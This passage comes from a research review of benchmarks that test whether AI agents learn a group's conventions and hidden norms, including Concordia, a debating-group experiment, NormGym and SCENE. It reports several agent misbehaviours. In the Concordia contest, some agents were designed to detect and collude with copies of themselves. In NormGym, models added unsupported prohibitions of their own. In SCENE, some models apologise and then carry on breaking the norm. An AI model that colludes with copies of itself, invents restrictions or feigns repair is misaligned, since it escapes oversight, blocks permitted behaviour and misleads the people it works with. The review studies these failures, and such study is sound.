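The expected score is the product of all seven factors. Suppose an agent has a base chance of 0.9, and a scenario makes two demands for which its abilities are 0.5 and 0.7. The other five factors are 0.9 each, so its expected score is:

0.9⁵ × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21

Because the model multiplies abilities, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. An agent with abilities of 1.0 and 0.2 would have an expected score of about 0.12, although its average ability is the same. Actual scores scatter around the expected score. Tešić and colleagues fit the model to each entry separately, using Bayesian inference to find the abilities and base chance that best account for its scores.

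Some lower-scoring entries rated higher on convention following than the winner did. The winner's estimated ability was 0.57 (94% interval 0.52 to 0.62), while team 5's lower-scoring entry had 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance, and Tešić and colleagues suggest that these entries may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

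The base chance has a larger effect than it seems, because it enters the product up to seven times. Putting the published estimates for these two entries into the formula gives:

| | Winning entry | Team 5 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Convention-following ability | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Visitor ability | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score, convention following only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
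| Expected score, convention following and visitor | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The winner's advantage largely disappears when the only demand is to follow a convention. But when the winner is also a visitor, like a newcomer joining a group, the model predicts a much better score for it than for the entry with the higher convention-following ability. A developer choosing an agent to join an established group would need to consider both estimates and how the agent treats the group.

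It is also unclear how far these numbers measure an ability to learn conventions. The model's only inputs are scores and labels. The winner's rules for the berry field don't take into account which colour is customary, so whatever they contribute to its 0.57 comes from something else, such as matching the local colour by luck or eating efficiently.

Some of the organisers' 16 labels always appeared together. Teaching and sanctioning, for example, marked exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of these scores could separate them. Others appeared in only a few scenarios, so their estimates are uncertain. Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates and every label that wasn't associated with lower scores, on the grounds that a demand should make a scenario harder. That is reasonable if the labels are right, but it means the remaining labels can't serve as independent evidence that these demands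 are difficult.

The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. If a label appears mostly in one game, an agent that plays that game badly for any reason, such as poor navigation, will appear to lack the ability the label names. The model predicted scores poorly for several entries, which the researchers left out when they compared abilities.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

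A successor contest in autumn 2024 used conversation instead of grid worlds with berries and rivers. It ran in Concordia, a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 25 teams that submitted agents.

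Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams with more money couldn't win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and choose the model's prompts.

The contest kept Melting Pot's visitor and resident modes and used five substrates:

- In Pub Coordination, friends decide which pub to go to, although they have different favourites and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
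- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants play a series of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, with time to talk before each decision.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison.

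Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they thought it would require, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Afterwards, they estimated how much each label changed an agent's expected score. The label for convention following lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did those for persuasion, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

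Only Reality Show had the convention-following label, which makes this result hard to interpret. The analysis can adjust for Reality Show's other labels, such as persuasion, because those also appear elsewhere. But it can't separate convention following from anything else unique to Reality Show. If agents scored badly there because they lost track of which game they were playing, the analysis would show the same penalty for convention following.

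The convention-following label is also defined more broadly than learning the ways of an existing group. It covers scenarios that encourage agents to adopt norms or patterns of coordination that emerge as they interact, which a group of strangers could do too. Pub Coordination, where friends try to end up in the same place, lacks the label, although it resembles the meeting problem that philosophers use to explain conventions. If a group of friends always went to the same pub on Fridays, the scenario could test whether a visitor adapts to that convention.

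Smith and colleagues warn that overfitting may account for part of the low average. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final, so the teams may have tuned the agents to particular situations. There were only 14 held-out scenarios. Gemma 2, the only model used in the contest, sometimes produced meaningless output, and teams often found that agents' actions didn't match what they had said in conversation. Without other models to compare, the organisers couldn't tell how many failures came from Gemma 2 and how many from the agents' design. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

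The rankings also changed when agents played with different partners. The organisers rated agents with Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from wins and losses. The agent with the highest rating in the main evaluation came last when the six finalists played one another, while the eventual winner had ranked fourth in that evaluation. The winner's developer had designed it to look for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

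Some teams again tried to make their agents recognize copies of themselves. One agent was designed to cooperate with any copies it detected, and another switched strategies depending on whether it identified potential colluders. In resident mode, where copies of the agent are in the majority, this could raise the score even if the agent didn't understand the unfamiliar players.

A more direct test of convention following would keep the substrate the same and change only how the established members behave. In Reality Show, one group could always take turns playing hawk, and another could always play dove. A control in which the visitor is told the convention would show how much of the difficulty comes from learning it rather than from playing the game.

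## Language models facing a hidden rule in a debating group

Wynn and colleagues set up a much simpler test than the Concordia contest. A newcomer joins two established members who answer exam questions and discuss their answers. Both members follow a rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, but nobody tells the newcomer about it. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the members share their reasoning. Otherwise they reply "No response."

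### Why the rules are arbitrary

Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules with no practical purpose. Thirty-eight require ordinary features of text, such as a dagger symbol, exactly two uses of the word "true", or fewer than 30 words. The other ten use made-up words. For example, members might begin every message with "gramblix" or write "drendal" instead of "and". A newcomer that writes "drendal" must have picked it up from the group.

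The same isn't true of every rule. Newcomers wrote at least three paragraphs in 65.8% of rounds when that was the rule, the highest rate for any rule, but wrote exactly three in only 21.4% of rounds when that was required. Many may have been writing three or more paragraphs anyway.

Human groups also enforce rules with no practical purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules", meaning that nobody else benefits directly when a person follows them. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it, which shows that these practices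 are rules rather than just habits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules help members see whether the group still punishes offenders. In their simulation, agents in groups of 100 meet in pairs. When an important rule is at stake, an agent gains 1 if its partner is willing to punish offenders and loses 1 if not, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. When a silly rule is at stake, the agent gains and loses nothing, apart from a small cost that punishers pay to signal their willingness, but it still learns whether its partner would punish. It estimates the share of punishers as:

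punishers seen / (punishers seen + non-punishers seen)

Both counts start above zero to represent earlier experience. A confident member of a group with 60% punishers might start with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowers its estimate of the share of punishers from 60% to 59%. A member whose confidence has been shaken might start with 1.2 and 0.8, and the same meeting lowers its estimate to 40%, which makes leaving look sensible.

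Silly rules that burden members little give shaken members more chances to correct a mistaken estimate before they leave. When nine in ten meetings involved silly rules, about 75% of shaken groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In groups that were confident from the start, silly rules only added to members' burden and made collapse more likely.

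Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit. Their agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry better when their group also forbade a harmless one. The agents learn by trial and error to gather 24 kinds of berries, worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. Groups without a rule never learned to avoid it, because the harm came so long after the mistake. In groups that forbade it, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour in which others saw the eater, and they could earn 15 points by punishing the eater. These groups learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry.

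In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain that skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another, so the useless rule gave agents practice at enforcing the useful one. In the 2020 experiments, though, the extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

The simulations suggest why a newcomer will often need to discover a group's rules, though neither tests how it would do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that important rules usually differ between groups for a reason, while silly rules can differ for no reason. A newcomer could guess that a group objects to dangerous driving, but not that it objects to bright feathers.

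### One question, step by step

The two established members run on GPT-5 nano and the newcomer on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With the lightning-bolt rule, a question goes like this:

1. All three agents answer alone. The members, who know the rule, include the emoji.
2. A random draw decides whether the newcomer takes part in the next round or only watches.
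3. If it takes part and its last message had the emoji, it receives both members' answers and reasoning. If the emoji was missing, it gets "No response."
4. The newcomer writes a new message. In most versions of the experiment, an added component then edits the message to fit the group.
5. After three rounds, the newcomer's latest answer is its final one.

The newcomer works through 50 questions. It mostly watches at first but soon takes part in nearly every round, and it always takes part in the last round of each question.

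A small model suits the newcomer role because it has a lot to gain from the members' help. A model that could answer the questions alone would lose little by ignoring the rule. But a small model's accuracy depends on both learning the rule and using the help well, so the share of rounds in which the newcomer's message follows the rule is a better measure of learning. This share can still understate what the newcomer eventually learned, because it includes the early rounds.

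### Memory and four added components

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%, much lower than when the members always shared their reasoning with the newcomer. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also rarely followed the rule when it had only this record. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a separate component for working out norms.

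The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the researchers never tell the memory-only newcomer that there is a rule. They instruct it to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others won't engage, and this could easily lead it to try being friendlier. In LoSoNA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score more than doubled after a mere hint that a pattern might exist. Giving the memory-only newcomer a similar hint would show how much the added components contribute.

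The four components all use a second language model to edit the newcomer's messages:

- Direct edit makes the message consistent with patterns in transcripts of the members' conversations.
- Infer and edit first writes a description of the rule based on those transcripts, then edits the message to fit it.
- Contrastive also looks at newcomer messages that the members refused to answer, and compares them with the members' own messages.
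- Theory of mind compares the newcomer's messages with the members', and estimates what each member believes the rule to be and how strongly that member enforces it.

Direct edit did best, following the rule in 61.4% of rounds on average. It can reproduce a pattern without describing it. Infer and edit depends on an accurate description, and its results varied greatly between models.

| Model inside the component | Average over components | Infer and edit |
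|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 34.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 63.3% |

If these averages give equal weight to each component and model, contrastive and theory of mind together averaged about 48%.

More elaborate reasoning about the members brought little further improvement. In a separate test on six rules with Qwen3 8B, the theory-of-mind method scored 20.0% and the infer-and-edit method scored 2.1%. Adding estimates of what the members thought about the newcomer raised the theory-of-mind score only to 21.1%, while increasing the model calls per update from five to seven.

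The type of rule also made a large difference:

| Type of rule | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or set phrase | 60.8% |
| Insert a made-up word, or begin or end in a set way | about 45% |
| Use a word at least a certain number of times | 41.8% |
| Replace a word with a made-up one | 30.1% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 17.2% |

Even Gemma 4 31B scored only 27.6% on rules with exact requirements, compared with 83.2% on rules that required a single insertion. Some of these failures may be counting errors. A control in which the models are told the rule would show how many, but Wynn and colleagues don't report one.

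Some of the researchers' prompts also conflicted with the rules. The contrastive component's editing prompt specifies plain text with "no special characters", yet about a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji. That may be why this component, running on Qwen3 8B, followed the rule requiring a star symbol 79.2% of the time but never followed the one requiring a star emoji. The theory-of-mind prompts include the statement that differences in length are not the norm, which is wrong when the rule is to write fewer than 30 words.

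The rates for individual rules are rough. Newcomers followed the check-mark rule 79.0% of the time in the researchers' analysis, but 54.5% of the time in the full list of results. That list includes 23 rules that aren't among the 48, and newcomers followed 20 of them less than 10% of the time. Only one of the 48 had a rate that low. The extra results may come from incomplete runs. If they don't, the 48 rules make the components look better at learning arbitrary rules than they are.

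### Copying habits along with the rule

In the first over-imitation experiment, the members kept their rule but also had harmless personal habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side". They didn't care whether the newcomer shared these habits. The newcomers copied them anyway, in many cases more often than they followed the rule. Combinations of component and model that followed the rule more often also copied more habits. Newcomers with the contrastive or theory of mind component, which uses the newcomer's own messages as well as the members', also copied habits, though somewhat less.

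Some of the components' written descriptions also got the rule wrong, so careless editing alone doesn't explain this. When the rule was to include a lightning bolt, one theory-of-mind description required the lightning bolt, a star, "side" and the made-up word "velmish", and gave an invented purpose for each. In another case the rule was to include a star, but the contrastive component's description required "velmish" and left out the star.

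Direct edit is weaker evidence of a failure to understand the rule, because it followed the researchers' instruction to match the patterns in the transcripts. Those patterns included the members' habits.

The newcomer also faced no penalty for copying in this experiment, and copying is clearly a mistake only when there is one. A newcomer that is unsure which of four features matters can include all four and get its reply, just as an employee who sees colleagues wearing ties but isn't sure they have to might sensibly wear one too.

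### When copying uses up the word limit

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members much longer habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. At five words per sentence, the A-to-Z series would take 130 words, leaving 70 for the answer and the rule. A selective newcomer would skip the series and do as well as before.

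Instead, both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with almost every component and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than 50%, whichever component it was running. The fall was greatest for the components and models that had copied most in the first experiment, which is the researchers' main reason for concluding that the newcomers kept copying.

This evidence is indirect, because accuracy and rule-following could also have fallen if the sonnets and twelve-step arguments in the transcripts were distracting, which may have made a small symbol harder to notice. Testing the same habits without a word limit would show how much of the fall came from distraction. The best direct evidence would be how often newcomers copied each habit with and without the limit.

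It's also unclear how strongly the limit discouraged copying. The newcomer's standard instructions already include a request for fewer than 200 words. The researchers report telling the components about the limit too, but it doesn't appear in any of the editing prompts in their appendix. Language models also often show some of the long habits, such as reasoning in bullet points or numbered steps, without any example to copy.

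### Could the newcomer have told a habit from a rule?

Suppose both members always include a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" in their messages. The rule could require any one of these or any combination, which makes 15 possibilities. A message with all four gets a reply under every possible rule, so a newcomer that always copies all four learns nothing more about which rule applies.

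To find out which features are required, the newcomer has to leave something out. If it drops the star and still gets a reply, the star isn't required. It could test all four features by sending four messages, each missing a different one. If the lightning bolt is the only rule, only one of those messages would be refused. But none of the components is prompted to try this.

A refusal can't show that a habit is optional. If the newcomer sends a star without a lightning bolt and gets "No response.", it learns that a star isn't enough, but a star could still be necessary. Only an accepted message without a star rules that out. The theory-of-mind prompts could lead the model to misread even this evidence, because they ask it to check whether every newcomer message breaks the supposed rule. If an accepted message had a lightning bolt but no star, the model might well treat the missing star as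 the violation. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a violation can be inappropriate when the newcomer is already following the rule.

The task is much easier if each habit belongs to only one member, as the researchers describe, because the newcomer can then rule out anything the other member doesn't do. The theory-of-mind component receives the members' messages without names, but it can still look for what they have in common, and its prompt includes an instruction to do so. If no habit is shared, a model that lists a personal habit as part of the rule has made an inference error, and such errors are the best support for Wynn and colleagues' conclusion that the models mimic behaviour without understanding what the group enforces.

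Their broader claim that current AI systems lack the capacity to make this distinction goes beyond what these experiments support. The newcomer never sees a member break the rule, so it gets no evidence like the mockery that revealed the Awá's rules. Its only feedback is the same two words, whatever it got wrong. Li and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more specific feedback, adding a shared habit to eight rules it had already mastered. It never mistook the habit for the rule, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight.

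## NormGym: learning a community's rule from its reactions

The newcomer in the debating group never saw anyone else break the rule, but in NormGym, the test that Li and colleagues built, every agent can see every breach. A careful newcomer could therefore learn the rule from other agents' mistakes without making any of its own.

### Two hundred steps in a café

The café is a grid of squares with a counter, chairs and three doors, and the newcomer shares it with five to nine other agents. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. Each agent has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. Orange, green and blue shirts mark three social groups, which matter for some rules. When an agent breaks the hidden rule, a red cross appears on that agent for one step.

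Scripts control the other agents. All but one take the shortest route the rule allows. The remaining one ignores the rule, so the newcomer can observe some violations.

The newcomer runs one errand after another for 200 steps. At each step the model sees a picture of the café and a list of positions, then writes its reasoning, its next move, its current belief about the rule and how confident it is. Unlike the memory-only newcomer in the debating group, it is told to infer the norm that the group follows, so NormGym doesn't test whether a model notices that there is something to learn.

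For each rule, the model then runs three new test errands in the same café and three on an unfamiliar floor plan, such as a bank or a library. With 50 rules, that makes 150 trials of each kind. Only the model's written belief carries over to the test, so a model that had learned the rule but described it badly would fail.

All 50 rules are arbitrary, like those in the debating group, and they fall into four families:

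- Access rules limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure rules limit how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules all concern the shape of the queue at the counter. In one, the queue goes one square to the right and then straight back.
- Allocation rules govern who gets what. In one, orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door.

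The newcomer's reward is:

10 × parts of the errand completed − 0.1 × steps − 5 × collisions − 20 × breaches

Suppose the shortest route takes 15 steps and crosses one forbidden square, while a legal detour takes 25. The short route scores 20 − 1.5 − 20 = −1.5 and the detour scores 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. Since a trial lasts at most 100 steps, a shortcut can save at most 10 points, so breaking the rule to save time never raises the score.

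An agent can score higher by doing nothing than by finishing its errand, though. Standing still for 100 steps scores −10, while finishing in 15 steps with two breaches scores −21.5. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary game-playing networks, one for each rule, for a million steps each, and many of these ended up mostly waiting. In the café, the simpler of two designs completed all its errands when the researchers removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, but only 10.7% with the penalties in place. With penalties, it waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of trials it only waited. The main score, joint success, therefore requires a completed errand as well as no breaches.

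### Scores by type of rule

These are the rates of joint success in the café where the models had learned the rule:

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 11 | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 16 | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
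| Allocation | 11 | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All | 50 | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the researchers ran these tests, so the scores don't show what the best current agents can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in a queue of almost any shape if someone described the shape, but it rarely worked out the shape on its own. Opus 5 was good at queues and worst at allocation, where it had to connect places with shirt colours or with who was already there. Most of Opus 5's failures were breaches, and in at least 36% of its trials it completed both parts of the errand but broke the rule.

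Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly luck. All three trials of a rule depend on the same belief, formed in one learning period, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, each overall score would have a standard error of about 7 points, and a gap of 11 points could easily arise by chance. Opus 5's 31-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much less likely to be luck.

On new floor plans, Opus 5 scored 51.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7%. These overall drops were modest, but scores for some rule families changed more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 69.4% to 44.4% on access rules and rose from 45.5% to 57.6% on procedure rules. A procedure rule such as "Move only on even-numbered turns" means the same in a bank as in a café, but a belief about a forbidden area may be useless elsewhere if the model described the area by its position in the café.

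The human score of 88% counts only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5, which had one learning period per rule. Li and colleagues collected the figure to check that people can solve the tasks, and it is good evidence that they can.

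When the newcomer was a weaker model, the other agents took longer over their errands and earned less. This is a poor measure of the harm from breaking rules, because the rules have no purpose and a newcomer that leaves by the wrong door harms nobody. A newcomer does harm the other agents when it blocks their way or pushes a waiting agent off its square, but it could do both even if it knew the rule perfectly.

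### Which evidence changes a belief

To track the models' learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each stated belief from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the right rule in different words). The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were fully correct. The models kept breaking the rule after that, so they had plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

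GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own beliefs as well as other models'. Thirty people checked 300 of the ratings, agreeing with 70% and disagreeing with 14%. They saw the model's rating and reasons before giving their own view, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red cross. The model kept its belief until it received a cross itself at step 96. Even if the rule had been real and only one breach in ten drew a cross, the chance of seeing none in 173 breaches would have been 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

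An overly strict belief about a community's rule is especially hard to correct from personal experience. A newcomer that follows it avoids some harmless actions, so it can learn that they are harmless only by watching others do them or by deliberately trying one.

Language models often neglect that kind of deliberate test. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The models could propose other sets of three and learn whether each one fitted. They mostly proposed sets that matched their current guess. If the guess is "increasing even numbers" and the rule is "increasing numbers", every such set fits, so the model never discovers its mistake. For the six models that reasoned at length, being told to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The same advice might help in NormGym,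 although an agent can lose 20 points on an experiment there.

### Whether the models had a fair chance to learn from others

Even an ideal learner would probably revise its beliefs most after breaking the rule itself. A newcomer that acts on its belief gets a cross only when the belief is wrong or incomplete, so almost every breach it commits is a reason to change that belief. When another agent breaks the rule, the newcomer's belief may already have predicted the cross. Most compliant moves, such as a step across an empty floor, fit nearly any rule, so they give it little reason to revise. To show that a model learns too little from others, researchers would need to compare its revisions with those of an ideal learner that saw the same events.

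The models also had a fuller record of their own breaches than of other agents' breaches. Whenever the newcomer broke the rule, the prompt included a written note about it. Another agent's breach appeared only as a cross in a picture that the model saw once, so the information was lost unless the model mentioned the cross in its reasoning or its belief. The written record listed everyone's positions over the last ten steps but noted only the newcomer's breaches, up to five of which stayed in the record for longer. If the researchers recorded everyone's breaches in words, they could see how much of the difference comes from the format.

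The short memory also makes it harder to learn from compliance. A newcomer may have to see several people leave before it notices that they all use the left door, and those departures may be more than ten steps apart. But the short memory doesn't explain the failure to learn from the 173 moves. There were about three per step, so any ten steps contained around 30, although spotting them required tracking both positions and shirt colours.

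It matters whether a newcomer can learn from others, because an agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it will inevitably do worse than one that already knows it. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. It measures this competence by how far an agent's results fall short of those of an agent that already knows the rules. In NormGym, an agent that can learn only by breaking the rule would fall short by at least one breach, or 20 points, during the learning period.

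### Learning by watching

A program can learn rules from compliance alone if it knows what the others want. Suppose a customer in the café walks past the nearest door and leaves by the left one. Without a rule, customers might do this one time in ten, but a rule requiring the left door would make it almost certain. Each exit like this multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about ten. A rule that starts at odds of 1 to 50 reaches 2 to 1 after two exits and 20 to 1 after three.

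In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a newcomer that reasons in this way. The newcomer joined three experienced agents in a game adapted from Melting Pot, with apple trees and a polluted river. It had a list of 68 possible rules, five of which the others followed. None of the agents punished each other. After 300 steps, the newcomer had found 83% of the rules in force on average.

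However, only about a third of the rules it was confident about were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the others cleaned it regularly. A learner that relies on compliance can easily mistake behavior that never happens for behavior that isn't allowed. Seeing a sanction or an unpunished exception would help it tell the difference.

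This newcomer also had a much easier task than the language models. It chose from a list of rules and could work out what the others would do if they were pursuing their own interests. A language model in NormGym has to come up with the rule on its own, and it doesn't know the other agents' errands, so it may not recognise when one of them takes a detour.

People seem to rely on others to learn norms more than the models do. According to the review *How we learn social norms*, people learn more about norms from others than from strictly personal experience. Li and colleagues' participants reported relying either mainly on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own breaches.

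But people also find some kinds of compliance hard to learn from. In *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021), 276 people played a star-collecting game with three computer-controlled players. Players could give up a move to zap someone, which harmed the target in some versions and helped it in others. People zapped more when the other players did, and they learned faster from seeing a player zap someone than pass up the chance. When zapping was harmful, people who started in a group that zapped didn't adapt after moving to one that never did. Many of NormGym's rules are prohibitions, which a newcomer can see only as things that nobody does, so people may be slow to learn them too.

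Sanctions against others should be easier to use. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents designed to learn from them. Each agent has a network that predicts whether the group would punish another agent's recent behavior. In a river-cleaning game, groups earned the most when their agents learned from every sanction, less when agents learned only from the sanctions they personally saw, and the least when agents had no such network. These agents developed their norms together over a very long training period, so the experiment doesn't show how a newcomer could learn a group's norms in 200 steps.

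NormGym's sanctions are also simpler than human ones. A red cross appears immediately and always marks a real breach. When people punish someone, an observer has to consider whether the punishment was justified. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) found in *What people learn from punishment* that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment, depending on what they already think of the authority that imposed it.

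### Invented rules and irrelevant habits

Models often added rules of their own to their final beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol, again acting as judge, classed 43% of the rules in Opus 5's beliefs as unsupported additions and another 29% as things the instructions already covered, such as avoiding collisions. In one case, where the hidden rule was that the queue bends left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

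If a newcomer invents a prohibition, sanctions won't correct the mistake, because obeying the invented rule isn't a breach. The mistake may lead to longer routes, but it lowers the main score only if it stops the newcomer from finishing. A newcomer can therefore pass the test while believing that the group forbids much more than it does.

Irrelevant habits can also interfere with learning. Li and colleagues added a shared habit to each of eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, and the model did worse on two of them. Both rules forbade a particular door, and in both cases the added habit was to pause after every move.

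In one of these two cases, the model took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. The habit misled it even though it hadn't mistaken pausing itself for the rule. The failures may be partly due to chance, since a model that solves a rule perfectly once won't always do so again. Repeating the test without the extra habits would show how often that happens.

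### Training on some rules and testing on others

Li and colleagues then tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn rules better. They used 33 rules for training and 17 others from the same families for testing, and compared four kinds of exercise:

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success in NormGym | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
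| Picking the rule from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The model became much better at the exercises, even with rules it hadn't trained on, but little of this carried over to the full test. The best success rate was 13.7%, or seven of 51 trials, and those seven successes could have come from as few as three rules. The trained models' beliefs still hardly changed after other agents followed or broke the rule. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about whether training would help a larger one.

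The comparison between exercises also has a flaw. Before practising, three of the four models learned to imitate successful runs by other language models. The fourth, which only judged moves, skipped this step and was the only one that didn't improve in NormGym, so some of the gains may come from the imitation. Testing a model that had only imitated would show how much the exercises added.

The exercises also gave the model an episode's full history, including other agents' past positions and sanctions. In the standard test, the newcomer's memory covers ten steps and a few of its own breaches, so a model that had learned to find a rule in a long record of other agents' behaviour would have had little chance to use that skill.

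## Language models in group chats with unstated habits

NormGym marks every breach with a red cross and instructs the model to look for a norm. In a group chat, members may show disapproval with a joke, an emoji or silence, and nobody tells a newcomer that there is anything to learn. The 2026 benchmarks SCENE and LoSoNA test language models under these conditions. Both come from Humalike, which sells social skills for AI agents. In Product Hunt's *Humalike* launch post, a co-founder calls these the skills "your agents have been missing", so low scores for current models suit the company's business.

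### SCENE: a chat whose members react

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) adds a model, the newcomer, to a chat with three or four scripted members. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the members, following private instructions that include the group's hidden norm and how to react if the newcomer breaks it. The newcomer sees only a description of the chat, short biographies and the messages so far. Whenever a member writes or reacts, the newcomer can send a message, add an emoji or stay silent. A chat lasts at most eight turns, and every member can act in each turn.

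In one chat, colleagues are looking for a fault in an address form, and the hidden norm is to answer factual questions in one word or one line. A member asks whether the tests are passing. Claude Opus 4.7 replies that the tests won't catch the fault, because they don't cover postcodes with an optional space. Another member ignores this and offers to run a different set of tests. Claude then states the cause of the fault.

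Gemini 3 Flash, which also acts as judge, labelled Claude's first reply a breach, the other member's change of subject a sanction, and Claude's next message a repair. But that message is longer than the first reply. The other member changed the subject by offering to run more tests, which is normal when something is broken, so Claude had little reason to take the offer as criticism.

SCENE's first measure is the repair rate:

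repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three turns / all sanctions

A repair can be an apology, a retraction or a change of style. The second measure is the correlation, across chats, between how many times members demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it and the share of the newcomer's later actions that broke it again. If a newcomer sees three demonstrations, breaks the norm, and then breaks it again in one of its four later actions, the two values for that chat are 3 and 25%. A correlation of −1 would mean that more demonstrations always went with a lower share of later breaches, and 0 would mean no relationship.

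| Model | Repair rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Each model took part in 1,000 chats, and members sanctioned it in more than half of them, so the 27-point gap in repair rates between Claude and Mistral is too large to be chance. The meaning of the gap is less certain, because a model that apologises and then carries on as before, the behaviour Anagnou and Salge warned about, still counts as having made a full repair. The judge also counted relapses, but Jacniacki and Bilski don't report them.

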